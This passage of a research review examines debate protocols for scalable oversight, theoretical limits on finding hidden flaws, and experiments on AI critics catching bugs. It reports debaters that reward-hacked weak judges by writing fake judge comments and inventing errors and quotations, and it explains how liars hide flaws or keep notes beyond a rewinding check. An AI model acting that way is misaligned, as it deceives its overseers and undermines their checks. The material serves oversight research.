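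She is in a much better position if she argues that the contract is bad. Suppose she marks 999 passages as right and one as wrong. The only way to change the conclusion is to change her mark on that one passage, so the FBS is 1, and under Bob's odds the debate goes straight to that passage. She can therefore win with the shortest possible argument if she knows where the flaw is, but if she only knows that there is one, she would have to guess which passage to mark.

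### Two ways to do without the flaw

FBS debate accepts the same class of arguments as prover-estimator debate, but it asks different things of Bob:

| | Prover-estimator debate | FBS debate |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's task | Give probabilities for the subclaims | Check the limit and draw a subclaim |
| Who picks the next subclaim | Alice | Bob, using the calculated odds |
| Where Bob's strategy comes from | A proof that a suitable one exists | A linear program he can solve |
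| Guarantee against a liar | A low average payoff over many questions | At least a ρ^(−d) chance of losing on every question |
| Order of play | Alice commits, then Bob adapts to her | Bob's strategy is the same against every Alice |
| A fragile argument for a true claim | May earn Alice too little | Loses at once |

Someone with only one question to settle can repeat an FBS debate until the remaining risk is small enough. They can't do this with prover-estimator debate, because its guarantee is average-case.

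Li and colleagues describe honesty as a *dominant strategy* for both sides, meaning a player should follow it whatever the opponent does. This is exactly true for an honest Alice with a suitable argument, because she always wins. The term applies more loosely to Bob, because the calculated odds protect him against every liar, but he would do better to go straight to the flaw if he knew where it was. Prover-estimator debate can use such knowledge, because a well-informed Bob gives better probabilities, whereas the prescribed Bob in FBS debate ignores it.

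The new protocol reduces Bob's work, but its training signal is not much stronger. For the five-level tree, the earlier bound on Bob's circuit was about 1.7 trillion gates multiplied by the length of the question. He now solves a problem with five unknowns at each level. He also needs no training, which avoids the difficulty Guan and Hou had in teaching him to give good probabilities. Alice still has to learn, and a lying Alice can still win up to 31 out of 32 debates in the same tree. Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that prover-estimator debate also needs about ρ^d debates to produce a useful signal. Li and colleagues report no experiments.

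### Why no checker can do much better

Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can find the flaw with far fewer questions, as long as human judgment is a black box. To make the result as strong as possible, they combine an honest Bob and the judge into a single checker and show it the entire tree of subclaims. The checker can exchange any messages with Alice and choose each question based on earlier answers, but it can ask the oracle only m questions.

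Suppose that every split in the tree has an FBS of at least ρ at the true answers. Then, for any such checker, there is a second set of human answers that reverses the conclusion, and the checker's probability of accepting the claim differs between the two by at most m/ρ^d. If the checker is to be right with probability at least 1 − ε in both cases, it needs

m ≥ (1 − 2ε)ρ^d.

If every split in the five-level tree has an FBS of 2, a checker that is right 99% of the time needs at least 32 questions, compared with about 145 for FBS debate. The two numbers differ by a constant factor that depends on the confidence required. If every claim is an AND of five true subclaims, the checker needs at least 3,063 questions, almost as many as there are leaves.

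The proof starts with the answers that make Alice's claim true. The checker queries each leaf with some probability, and these probabilities add up to at most m. The proof then picks a sensitive block of leaves at random, with probability proportional to the block weights that define R, the FBS of the whole tree. Each leaf is in the chosen block with probability at most 1/R. Averaged over the choice of block, the checker therefore has at most an m/R chance of querying any leaf in the block, so there is at least one block for which its chance is at most m/R. Changing the human answers on that block makes the claim false, but the checker can detect the change only if it queries one of the changed leaves.

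To complete the argument, Li and colleagues show that R is at least ρ^d by building a hidden flaw from the top of the tree down. At the top, there is always a set of subclaims that would flip the conclusion but receives at most a fraction 1/ρ of the checker's questions. Within each of those subclaims, they find another such set, which reduces the fraction to at most 1/ρ². At the bottom, the fraction is at most 1/ρ^d.

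This multiplication is a reason to use fractional weights. Ordinary block sensitivity, the largest number of sensitive blocks that don't overlap, can grow faster than expected when functions are nested. Gilmer and colleagues discuss a function of six variables whose block sensitivity is 4 on every input. They found that when this function is nested in itself, the growth per level approaches a factor of 4.5, not the 4 that earlier work had assumed. The fractional measure can never grow faster than the product of its values at each level.

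The argument works for a flaw placed at random, so a liar doesn't need to predict where the checker will look, or even know where the flaw is. Talking to Alice doesn't help the checker. Aaronson reports a similar result by Raz and colleagues that, with a single prover, any number of rounds of conversation saves no queries compared with one written proof.

The limit applies to Bob's queries as well as the judge's. Doubly-efficient debate does not escape it, because the theorem counts Bob's predictions of the leaves' answers as queries. Almost all the work is in searching for the error. If Bob could see it at once, a judge would need to read only 15 bits to check the AND tree with 3,125 leaves, by the rule that Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved for all-powerful debaters.

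In July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open whether stability was necessary. The lower bound largely settles this for black-box judges. A fragile argument can contain a flaw that a person would recognise on sight, yet an honest debater who can read the whole argument may have no efficient way to find it. Changing the speaking order, the scoring or the use of cross-examination cannot remove this difficulty as long as the checker learns about human judgment only by asking questions.

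### What the lower bound assumes

The theorem requires all the questions at the leaves to be different. If every leaf of a large AND held the same question, the FBS at each split would look high, but one answer would settle all of them. Real arguments often contain milder repetition. Fifty papers that use the same dataset raise 50 different questions, but finding a fault in the dataset could answer many of them.

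The black-box assumption rules out using some human answers to predict others, because it allows answers to change on any set of leaves without affecting the rest. But human judgments usually have patterns. For example, a lawyer who finds one badly drafted clause will look harder at other clauses by the same author. If Bob knows reliable patterns like this, he may be able to search more efficiently than the bound allows. A liar would then try to put the flaw where the patterns don't help Bob find it.

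The theorem also takes the tree as given and treats the tree's result as the answer. A claim may have another argument with a lower FBS or fewer levels, as in the example of whether the largest human is male. So the bound sets a minimum on the work anyone must do to check a particular fragile argument, but Alice may be able to avoid that work by finding a better argument.

Li and colleagues suggest two ways past the barrier. One is to use Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice, perhaps by exploiting the limits on her computing power. The lower bound allows Alice any strategy, and in its proof she behaves exactly the same when her claim is false as she would if it were true. If her computing power is limited, she might be unable to keep this up under questioning, though the attempt to catch her with planted problems shows how hard that is to prove.

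Their other suggestion is to drop the black-box assumption. The theorem IP = PSPACE shows that a single untrusted prover can convince a fast verifier of the answer to any problem in PSPACE. Its proof uses the step-by-step description of the computation, which the verifier can turn into algebra. Li and colleagues think this approach is implausible for human judgment, because someone would have to "read the code" behind a person's answers. They leave open whether weaker knowledge of how people judge would be enough.

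## Do other models of the judge, the debaters or the problem narrow the gap?

If an honest opponent cannot find the flaw in an argument, one option is to have no opponent, only a single prover who may lie. Complexity theory shows that a judge can check such a prover's claims. The theorem IP = PSPACE shows this for every question in PSPACE. The PCP theorem shows that a prover can write the proof of any NP statement in a form that lets the judge catch an error by reading a few random bits. Neither method needs anyone on the judge's side to search for the flaw, but both require the judge to know every step of the computation.

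### Why one prover fails with a black box

The proofs of these theorems turn the computation into polynomials. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, so a lie about a single step changes the polynomial almost everywhere, and a check at a random point will probably expose it. This requires a formula for each step. Nobody has such a formula for a step that asks a person whether a passage is sound, and a lie about one passage can't be detected by checking the others.

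A theorem *relativizes* if it still holds when everyone can consult the same black box, whatever the box contains. IP = PSPACE does not relativize. *A Relativizing MIP for BQP* (Aaronson, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) cites a black box constructed by Fortnow and Sipser for which some coNP questions have no single-prover proof. The sealed program with 80-bit inputs shows the difficulty. Suppose it never crashes, and an honest prover convinces the judge of this. If the program did crash on one input, a liar could send the same messages, and a judge who can run only a few inputs would almost certainly miss the bad one. In a debate, an all-powerful Bob would name that input. The 2018 debate theorem relativizes because it relies on Bob to expose false claims, where the single-prover theorems rely on algebra, so Bob has to be able to find the error.

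Limiting the liar's computing power does not help. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024), in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*, studied computations that take t steps and consult a random oracle, a black box whose answers are random but fixed in advance. They proved that no single-prover protocol lets a judge verify all such computations with far fewer than t queries, even if the two sides exchange many messages and the liar is limited to polynomial time. Their liar runs the honest prover's program but feeds it one altered oracle answer. The messages are then exactly what an honest prover would send if that answer were true, so a judge who never makes that query cannot detect the lie. Because lying this way takes no more computation than proving honestly, the construction is unaffected by the limits on Alice's computing power that Li and colleagues suggested exploiting to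 get past their own black-box bound.

### Proofs that tolerate wrong answers

Chen and colleagues avoid this impossibility by restricting which computations the prover may defend. They call a computation *ε-robust* if its result stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. To defend a false result, Alice then has to misreport more than that fraction, and the judge can catch her by sampling. Barnes and Christiano were already willing to trust arguments of this kind in 2020. But the judge also has to stop Alice from choosing her answers after she learns which ones he will check, and has to know that her answers really lead to her result. One of Chen and colleagues' protocols does this as follows:

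1. Alice carries out the computation and lists every question to a person, with the answer she predicts.
2. She sends the judge a short cryptographic fingerprint of the list. She cannot feasibly change an entry later without changing the fingerprint.
3. She proves that she knows a list that has this fingerprint and leads to her result.
4. The judge picks 2/ε entries at random. Alice reveals them, and the judge puts those questions to people. She loses if any answer is wrong.

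The third step can use the classical single-prover methods because the computation now takes its answers from a list instead of consulting a black box. If ε is 1%, people answer 200 questions, whether the list has 10,000 entries or 10 million. A list with more than 1% wrong answers passes this check at most about 13% of the time, and repeating the protocol lowers that probability.

The table lists the resources that the four protocols need, up to logarithmic factors and a factor for the strength of the cryptography. The full computation involves ℓ questions in d levels, where questions at one level may depend on answers from earlier levels. Its longest chain has D steps, and its input has n bits. In the first two rows, the liar's chance of success is at most 2^(−σ).

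| Condition on the computation or the oracle | Liar's computing power | Questions the judge asks | Judge's running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε-robust, no question depends on an earlier answer | Unlimited | σ/ε | σ(εℓD + 1/ε + n) |
| ε-robust, questions may depend on earlier answers | Unlimited | σd/ε | σd(εℓD + 1/ε + n) |
| ε-robust, using cryptography | Polynomial time | 1/ε | 1/ε + n |
| The oracle is a low-degree polynomial, using cryptography | Polynomial time | 1 | n |

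An honest Alice needs only polynomial time in each case. In the robust cases, nobody has to find a hidden flaw, because the condition rules out false arguments with only a few flaws. It also rules out the factoring trick, in which one wrong answer about an interval reverses the conclusion.

Alice still has to carry out the whole computation, as in doubly-efficient debate, and the judge needs a description of it. Chen and colleagues leave open how to handle tasks that people do not know how to perform, for which the judge would have no description.

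### Robustness and sensitivity

A robust computation has a low fractional block sensitivity (FBS). Li and colleagues show this by giving each of the ℓ answers a weight of 1/(εℓ). Reversing the result requires changing more than εℓ answers, so the weights of any set of answers that can reverse it add up to more than 1. All the weights add up to 1/ε, so the FBS is at most 1/ε.

A low FBS does not guarantee that a computation tolerates wrong answers. A contract with exactly one bad passage among 1,000 has an FBS of 1, but changing the answer about that passage reverses the result, so the computation can fail when only 0.1% of the answers are wrong.

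The two approaches also differ for arguments that satisfy both conditions. In the earlier five-level tree, a majority decides each claim, and four of the five subclaims in every split agree with the claim above them. To defend a false conclusion, Alice has to misreport at least 32 of the 3,125 leaves. A judge who samples leaves evenly needs about 450 questions to catch her with 99% confidence, compared with about 145 in FBS debate. With ten levels, the numbers are about 44,000 and 4,700. FBS debate needs fewer because Bob skips the subclaims that Alice has conceded. Alice also has less to write, because she expands only the subclaims he draws.

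### Is human judgment robust enough?

Chen and colleagues consider robustness a natural condition for human judgment because people make mistakes. They suggest making a task more robust by rephrasing questions or asking several people and taking the majority answer, but they leave open how to formalise this and which realistic tasks would qualify.

This kind of redundancy doesn't help with the contract. Suppose five people judge each of its 1,000 passages and the majority decides. Changing three answers can still reverse the verdict on one passage, and so on the contract. The computation therefore tolerates only two wrong answers out of 5,000 (ε = 0.04%), and the judge's sample of 2/ε questions is the whole list. Asking more people about each passage protects against careless individuals, but the result still depends on every passage. Conclusions that pool many separate judgments, such as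 whether most papers in a field support an assumption, are much more likely to be robust.

The alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute has proposed testing for robustness during the debate. The team assumes that people are wrong about some unknown fraction ε of the questions, and that these errors need not cancel out. The protocol would try to detect whether errors on that scale could reverse the answer, and report uncertainty if they could. The judge would then know which results to distrust, but those results would remain unsettled.

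### One question about a polynomial

The last row of the table puts no limit on how fragile the computation is. It assumes that a low-degree polynomial gives the oracle's answers and that the judge may ask for the polynomial's value at any point, including points that don't correspond to real questions.

Alice commits to one polynomial, G, that encodes her list of questions and another, F, that encodes her answers. The judge picks a random point u, gets G(u) and F(u) from her, and asks the oracle whether F(u) is the right answer to G(u). If even one of her answers is wrong, F differs from the correct polynomial at nearly every point. For a computation of a million steps and an oracle of degree 1,000, the two can agree at no more than about a billion points. If the judge chooses from 2^128 points, the chance of missing the error is at most about 3 in 10^30. One oracle question is therefore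 enough to detect a wrong answer anywhere in the list, and nobody has to locate it first.

The assumption is hard to apply to people. A lawyer can judge two passages of a contract, but not a random point on a polynomial that passes through both. The assumption makes more sense for a database, since a computer can extend any table of entries to a polynomial. However, computing the polynomial's value at a random point generally involves every entry. Chen and colleagues describe the result as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine learning model could learn. If such a model were used in place of people, the protocol would check Alice's answers against the model and would not detect where the model's answers differed from people's.

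### Rewinding the prover

A judge who controls the computer that runs Alice can save her state and return to it. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) uses this to replace the cryptographic fingerprint. Alice encodes her list but does not send the encoded version. Each time the judge wants to read a symbol of it, he restores Alice to her state just after she finished the list and asks her for that symbol. She cannot fit her answer to his other questions because she has not seen them. Cross-examination relies on saved copies of an AI debater in the same way.

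For ε-robust computations, this protocol needs a number of oracle queries proportional to 1/ε and works even against a liar with unlimited computing power. Guan and colleagues cite recent AI-discovered results against the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how hard logic problems are, as one reason to avoid cryptographic assumptions. The protocol's guarantee fails if Alice can keep notes somewhere the judge does not rewind, so an AI agent that can write to outside files would have to lose that access during the check.

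Guan and colleagues tested the protocol on handwritten digits. Their judge, like the one in the 2018 debate experiment, was a classifier that identified a digit from six pixels. The computation showed the classifier many random sets of six pixels from an image and checked whether most of its answers named a particular digit. The largest version queried the classifier about 67 million times. The verifier needed to query it about 76 times, and had at most a one-in-a-trillion chance of accepting a wrong result. Alice's proof took about 60 times as long as the computation.

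So few questions were enough because the votes were lopsided. The 76 random checks are that reliable only if a liar has to misreport roughly 30% of the answers. The experiment shows that the protocol is efficient when robustness holds, but its oracle was a program, so it does not show how often human judgments are that robust.

### Learning what the judge accepts

Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, question the focus on worst-case problems. According to a widely held thesis, an ordinary or quantum computer can efficiently simulate any physical machine. AI systems are therefore unlikely to solve the worst cases of NP-hard problems. If a system such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, seems to do so, it has probably learned something about the cases that occur in nature. Lechner and colleagues conclude that a theory of debate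 should explain how debaters learn to give correct answers, because a winning strategy can exist even if no training process finds it.

In their model, the debaters know a set of possible judges but not which one they face. With best play, the Proposer can win before a given judge only by defending the answer that this judge's rules make correct. Each round has four steps:

1. The environment poses a question.
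2. The Proposer answers yes or no.
3. The Proposer and the Responder exchange a fixed number of arguments.
4. The judge declares which answer the exchange supports.

The debaters see the verdict but never learn the correct answer. Lechner and colleagues count how many of the Proposer's answers are wrong.

They first consider debaters who cooperate to make as few mistakes as possible. They define a number called the *debate learning dimension* from a tree of all possible exchanges and verdicts. They prove that this number equals the smallest limit on mistakes that a deterministic pair of debaters can guarantee, however long the debates continue. If the dimension is infinite, no deterministic pair can guarantee any limit.

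For opposing debaters, the result depends on how they are scored. In one example with a single question, the Proposer can use a good argument or a bad one. The judge gives the correct answer if the Proposer uses the good argument, and whichever answer the Responder names if the Proposer uses the bad one. If the Responder always names the Proposer's answer, a Proposer who gives the wrong answer with the bad argument wins every round. A Proposer who starts at random and changes only after a loss will start this way a quarter of the time and never change, so the pair makes at least 250 mistakes on average in 1,000 rounds.

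This passive Responder is still optimal for minimising worst-case losses, because a perfect Proposer would beat any Responder every time. Lechner and colleagues therefore propose minimising *regret*, which leaves out the rounds in which the Proposer gave an irrefutable argument for the correct answer. A Responder with no regret has to contradict the bad argument, and the expected number of mistakes falls to at most 1.5. The example is a good reason to reward debaters for refuting whatever they can. It is weaker evidence against ordinary training, because that would also give a Responder that kept losing winnable debates a reason to change its behaviour.

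Cooperative debaters can do much better than opposing ones, even when the goal is to minimise regret. In another example, the correct answer to nearly every question is "no", but defending it requires an argument that nobody can predict. Opposing debaters who minimise their worst-case regret can get half of all answers wrong, while cooperative debaters make at most one mistake. But this result assumes that both debaters want to find the truth, which is what debate is supposed to bring about. A developer also could not reward them directly for making few mistakes, because the correct answers are never available.

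Mistakes by the judge make learning much harder. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the labels, its error rate can fall to about the rate of wrong labels. In debate, if the learning dimension is d and the judge gives k wrong verdicts, the number of mistakes can grow in proportion to kd. Lechner and colleagues give a strategy that makes at most 16kd mistakes on average, which matches this growth up to a constant factor. In one of their examples, cooperative debaters make fewer than nine mistakes on average with a reliable judge, but at least 150 if the judge gives 100 wrong verdicts on average.

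The model doesn't show that bounded debaters can find hidden flaws, because it counts mistakes but not computing time. Its optimal learner compares all possible future debates before each move, which would be infeasible for most real problems. The appeal to nature also applies only to the original questions, such as a protein's shape, which no one chose to be hard to predict. Even when the original question is easy, a liar can choose subclaims that are hard to check.

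### Counting only what the judge reads

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues define the *debate query complexity* of a problem as the fewest bits a judge can read, counting both the question and the transcript, and still always reach the right verdict when one side plays perfectly. The transcript can be any length.

Their main theorem is that the logarithmic bound on this number covers exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE plus a fixed piece of advice for each question length. The judge cannot do much better when the answer may depend on any of the question's n bits, because it has to be able to reach each of them, and choosing among n places takes at least log₂ n bits. Letting the judge make random choices and be wrong up to a third of the time saves at most about three bits.

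For a question of a million bits, the judge must read at least about 20 bits. The upper bound is log₂ m + 3 bits, where m is the number of logic gates needed for the calculation that the judge would otherwise make at the end of the debate. If m is the square of the question's length, the judge reads 43 bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also show why it would be hard to prove that a particular problem needs many more bits than the minimum. For a problem in NP with questions of n bits, even a lower bound of log₂ n + 6 would show that the problem needs circuits of at least 8n gates, while the best proven bound they cite is about 5n.

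The judge may need to read only a few bits even when the debaters have to do an enormous amount of work. In the game with 100 variables, suppose the judge needs 1,000 gates to check the formula at the end. By the theorem, the judge has to read only 13 bits. But Bob still has to find replies that keep a false formula false, and if he guesses wrong, the judge will read those 13 bits and reach the wrong verdict. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as open problems whether the logarithmic bound still holds when debaters have limited computing power, and how to count questions to people, whose judgment nobody can write out as a circuit.

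## How well do AI critics find flaws that are known to be there?

The theory of debate predicts how much searching an honest debater has to do, but only experiments can show how well language models search. Researchers can measure this by giving a model work with a known flaw, which somebody either planted or found later. A model that reads the work and points out problems, as Bob does in a debate, is called a *critic*, and its hit rate is the share of known flaws it finds.

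### Telling that an answer is bad and naming the flaw

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI compared two skills that a critic needs: telling whether an answer has a flaw, and describing the flaw. They trained language models to do both, and also to write answers. The main task was to summarise one aspect of a passage.

For each question, a model wrote two answers, and the researchers chose between them in two ways. One method used the model's own yes-or-no judgments. The other used its critiques, counting an answer as poor if a person agreed that the critique was valid and serious. If models could explain every problem they noticed, both methods should lead to equally good answers. For the summaries, choosing by critique gave worse answers, and larger models did not close the gap.

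The same gap appeared in a logic task where a computer can find the flaw in one quick pass. The model saw a formula and a proposed true/false value for each variable, and had to name a part of the formula that those values violated. A model can therefore fail to name a flaw even when finding it requires no hard search, so better training might fix some failures that look like obfuscation. The gap was reversed for six-digit addition and a set of reading-comprehension questions.

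Saunders and colleagues suggest another cause that is harder to fix. A model might recognise a summary's writer from the style and guess that the summary is flawed because that person's summaries often are. The model would then have no specific flaw to point to.

Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained CriticGPT, a critic for code. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. The contractors could consult a critic as they worked and were asked to choose bugs that it missed in at least one of three attempts. Other contractors, with a median of five years' experience in Python, then spent about 50 minutes reviewing each example. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than these reviewers.

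By a rough extrapolation, a model not trained to write critiques would have needed about 30 times as much computation in its initial training to match CriticGPT. But the critics reported some bugs that did not exist, and longer critiques contained more of these. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer that did not exist.

This is one of the few experiments in which people tried to make flaws hard to find. But each contractor knew where the bug was and could explain it in a sentence or two, which someone who writes an obfuscated argument cannot do.

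### Bugs that somebody found later

Most recent tests use bugs from the history of real programs. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 pull requests from public projects, each of which introduced a bug that people later confirmed. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the change was merged, and people found the other half only afterwards. The critics could explore and run the whole program, but nobody told them there was a bug. Each critic listed its findings, with the most serious first, and three language models voted on whether any finding matched the known bug.

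The results below are averages over the two halves:

| Model | Bug is the first finding | Bug is among the first five | Findings per review | Cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 42% | 72% | 6.3 | $2.97 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 58% | 2.8 | $1.76 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37% | 57% | 3.1 | $1.77 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 37% | 56% | 3.1 | $0.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36% | 48% | 2.3 | $1.22 |
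| GPT-5 mini | 30% | 44% | 3.1 | $0.13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25% | 33% | 2.9 | $0.24 |

Yang and colleagues emphasise the rise from 48% to 72% between Opus 4.6 and Opus 5, which took about five months in 2026. This is partly because Opus 5 lists almost three times as many findings. If only the first finding counts, the rise is from 36% to 42%. This matters because in many versions of debate, Bob can dispute only one step.

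Opus 5 lists about six problems per review, and roughly one in eight of those problems matches the known bug. Nobody measured how many of the rest were false alarms. They may be real bugs that nobody had recorded, trivial complaints or mistakes. A person would have to check them to find out, and in a debate that person would not have the known bug to compare them with.

Opus 5 found 80% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64% of those they had missed. The second figure is impressive, since the reviewers had approved those changes. But the test could include only bugs that somebody eventually found, which leaves out any that were too well hidden for anyone to notice.

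The critics' odds of detecting a bug were about 2.6 times as high when it was visible in the changed lines as when they had to know the rest of the project, compare files or run the program to find it. They were also less likely to detect bugs in larger changes. On 800 further tasks from two very large private programs at one company, performance fell by up to 25.5%, partly because fewer of the bugs were visible in the changed lines. Some critics also trusted misleading comments in the code, which a dishonest author could write on purpose.

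The critics seldom looked for a witness in the strict sense, which here means an input on which the program fails. They could have run the program to find one, but Opus 5 executed code in only 9.7% of its turns. It mostly read and searched, then described what it thought was wrong. Such a description may not convince a judge, even when it matches a known bug.

### Why another test gives half the hit rate

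Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) report in *CR-Bench-v2* that the best critics they tested found only about a third of the known bugs in 174 pull requests from 11 public Python projects. A language model had already removed bugs that it classified as impossible for a reviewer to infer from the code, so impossible tasks alone do not explain the low hit rate.

The gap between the two studies is smaller than it looks. Pereira and colleagues used older or smaller models, and people reported all their bugs after the change was in the program. GPT-5 mini, which was used in both tests, found 33.7% of the bugs in Pereira and colleagues' test and 33.4% of the later-discovered bugs in Yang and colleagues' test. The match may be partly luck, since the two groups used different projects and instructions, but it suggests that the choice of models and bugs explains much of the gap.

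This test also showed that a critic can seem careful and still miss the known bug. A comment counted as useful if it identified that bug or made another valid suggestion. Gemini Code Assist, a commercial reviewing tool from Google, made useful comments 78% of the time but found only 8.1% of the known bugs.

The usefulness scores are uncertain because language models were used to classify comments as valid or invalid. When three experienced developers labelled 60 comments, the model judge's labels matched the majority label on 71.7% of them. The two strongest critics found nearly half of the most severe bugs and about a quarter of the medium-severity ones.

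*Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) tested whether several commercial and open-source tools could find issues that human reviewers had raised, and the tools found about 40% of them. These issues are less clear-cut than confirmed bugs, since reviewers also raise matters of taste.

### What more searching buys

In Yang and colleagues' experiments, giving GPT-5.6 Luna more time to reason when looking for bugs raised its hit rate from 36% to 57%, but cost 23 times as much. Prompting critics to explore more widely improved the hit rate by up to 5.8% and cost only 10% more. Using several agents improved it by 4.7% at more than five times the cost.

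These gains are smaller than they would be if each attempt had an independent chance of finding each bug. A critic with a 50% chance per attempt would then find 97% of the bugs in five attempts. Critics seem to find the same easy bugs repeatedly and miss the same hard ones. The limit on how many findings count may also lower the scores. Pereira and colleagues had critics review and revise their own comments. This helped every model, but GPT-5.2, the strongest on its first attempt, gained only three to six percentage points.

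In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, OpenAI researchers Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) tested a reviewer that their company uses on its own code. They gave it different amounts of computation and tested it on bugs that people had already confirmed. It found a large share of them with a small fraction of the computation needed to write the code. More computation mainly reduced false alarms. With less computation, the share of bugs it found fell faster on code written by a model than on code written by people.

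This is encouraging for debate because it suggests that refuting bad code often takes less effort than writing good code. But an earlier AI reviewer had found all the bugs in the test, so the experiment left out the bugs that such reviewers tend to miss, which are the ones a liar would choose. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that their test covers only issues people had already identified.

They also let the deployed reviewer miss some bugs to reduce false alarms, because programmers stop using a tool that wastes their time. They would accept more false alarms from a critic used in training, where these do less harm. We can therefore learn little about a critic's ability from its hit rate without its false-alarm rate, since a critic that flagged every line would find every bug.

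A critic's silence is evidence only about flaws that it would probably have found. Suppose a program has an even chance of containing a bug, and the critic finds 72% of bugs and never raises a false alarm. If it reports nothing, the chance of a bug falls to about 22%. But if the author would hide any bug so well that the critic would find it only once in a thousand attempts, the chance stays at almost exactly 50%. The judge cannot tell from the critic's hit rate on ordinary bugs which case applies.

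### Critics for mathematical proofs

Training can reward a critic for the right verdict without teaching it to find the error. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *DeepSeekMath-V2* when they trained a model to check proofs. Mathematicians gave each proof a score of 1 if it was complete, 0.5 if it had minor errors and 0 if it had a fatal one. The checker listed the problems it found and then gave its own score, and its reward was higher the closer that score was to the mathematicians' score.

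A checker could therefore earn the full reward by giving a bad proof a score of 0 and inventing the reason. To prevent this, the researchers trained a second model to check whether the problems the checker listed were real and justified the score, and made its rating part of the checker's reward. The average quality of the checker's explanations rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed as accurate as before.

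So a critic can become better at naming flaws without becoming better at detecting them. But the second model that supplied the reward also measured the improvement, so some of the gain may come from learning to write criticisms that this model scores highly. Li and colleagues describe this arrangement as similar to debate, with one model criticising a proof and another criticising the criticism.

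Shao and colleagues also found that checking a reported error was easier than finding one, as the theory assumes. More attempts caught more real errors, so they eventually replaced human labels with repeated checks by the models. If no attempt found a real error, they labelled the proof correct. For the hardest problems, they kept revising proofs until one passed all 64 checks or they ran out of rounds.

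This worked well on competition problems. The system scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate competition, with human experts assessing its proofs. But the reliability of 64 checks depends on whether they fail independently. If each check has an independent 10% chance of spotting a particular error, all 64 will miss it only about once in 850 cases. But if all the checks share a blind spot for that error, passing 64 of them is hardly better than passing one.

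Training can also push the proof writer towards such errors, because its reward comes from the checker. Shao and colleagues responded by training the checker on new proofs that were hard to check. They did not report how often the checker found deliberately hidden errors.

Smaller models may be better at checking proofs than their verdicts suggest. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) compared four small open models with two leading commercial ones on human-graded competition proofs. The small models were at most about 10% less accurate, but up to 25% less consistent when they judged the same proof again. With better prompts, the open model Qwen3.5-35B did as well as Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

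*AdvancedMathBench* (July 2026) tested the leading models of the time on problems up to doctoral level and found that they missed critical errors in proofs. Models that were good at writing proofs were not always as good at checking them, so two copies of one model may not be evenly matched as Alice and Bob. Models have improved quickly at mathematics since then, and the strongest current ones may do better.

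### Critics trained by debating

In the experiments on code and proofs, researchers scored critics against known errors, whereas in debate training Bob earns a reward for convincing the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues tried debate training at Google DeepMind on competition mathematics problems. One model, comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash, played both debaters. Alice wrote a solution, Bob criticised it, and a weaker model judged whether Alice's final answer was right. The researchers used the known answers only to measure the results.

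Without Bob, Alice learned to fool the judge. Her solutions began to include comments that seemed to come from the judge, and her accuracy fell as her reward rose. With Bob, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with Bob, 72.6% without him, and 77.3% when training used the correct answers.

These figures measure Alice's solutions, not how often Bob found a real error. Bob pointed out steps that Alice had skipped, but he also quibbled over the wording of problems and eventually stopped admitting that correct solutions were correct. When the researchers weakened the judge, Bob made up errors and quotations. When his critiques had no length limit, he won almost every debate by writing long ones that persuaded the judge.

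Kenton and colleagues think that current models will by default learn to exploit the judge during training, unless the rules prevent it. They describe a similar experiment on easier problems, in which Alice's answers also improved while Bob learned to win with unfounded criticism. Their solution was to limit critiques to 150 words, which may also cut short the explanation of a subtle error.

They also trained Bob separately with the correct answers. He learned to say whether a solution was right when they rewarded him for that, and did it well, but he improved only slowly when they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the truth. This resembles the gap that Saunders and colleagues found, except that Bob may know the flaw and be able to describe it, yet fail because the judge is stubborn or erratic. The experiment does not separate this from a failure to locate the flaw.

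In their blog post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare Bob to a defence attorney who argues as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty. They mostly do not mind if he lies, because only Alice's first answer is used after training. This is a reasonable way to build a better Alice, but her accuracy is weak evidence that Bob can find flaws, since she may have learned to write clear, correct solutions because they are hardest to attack.

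In this experiment, more rounds of argument helped only when the judge was weak. Letting Alice reply to Bob then kept the verdicts more reliable and improved her accuracy. But *When does debate help a weak judge?*, which covers code, logic and mathematics, found that the judge did just as well without replies, seeing only the solution and the critic's first speech. The critic in that study could choose to agree with the solution.

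### Tests of the newer protocols

Guan and Hou's experiment with small Llama models appears to be the only published test of prover-estimator debate with language models. Neither debater learned much, and the experiment differed from the theory in more ways than model size.

Bob gave a probability for each subclaim in the experiment. In the theory, he also states how the subclaims depend on one another, because otherwise Alice could benefit from the factoring trick.

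Guan and Hou also interpreted stability differently. They had a stronger language model check each final subclaim several times and took the majority answer. This makes the last judgment more reliable, but Alice could still build fragile arguments, and the completeness theorem does not cover those.

The researchers planned to compare the protocol with an ordinary recursive debate, in which a challenger attacks one subclaim, but they report no results from that comparison. So there is no evidence yet on whether probabilities work better than searching for the flaw. They suggest testing arguments with hidden flaws only after making the judge reliable and teaching Bob to give good probabilities.

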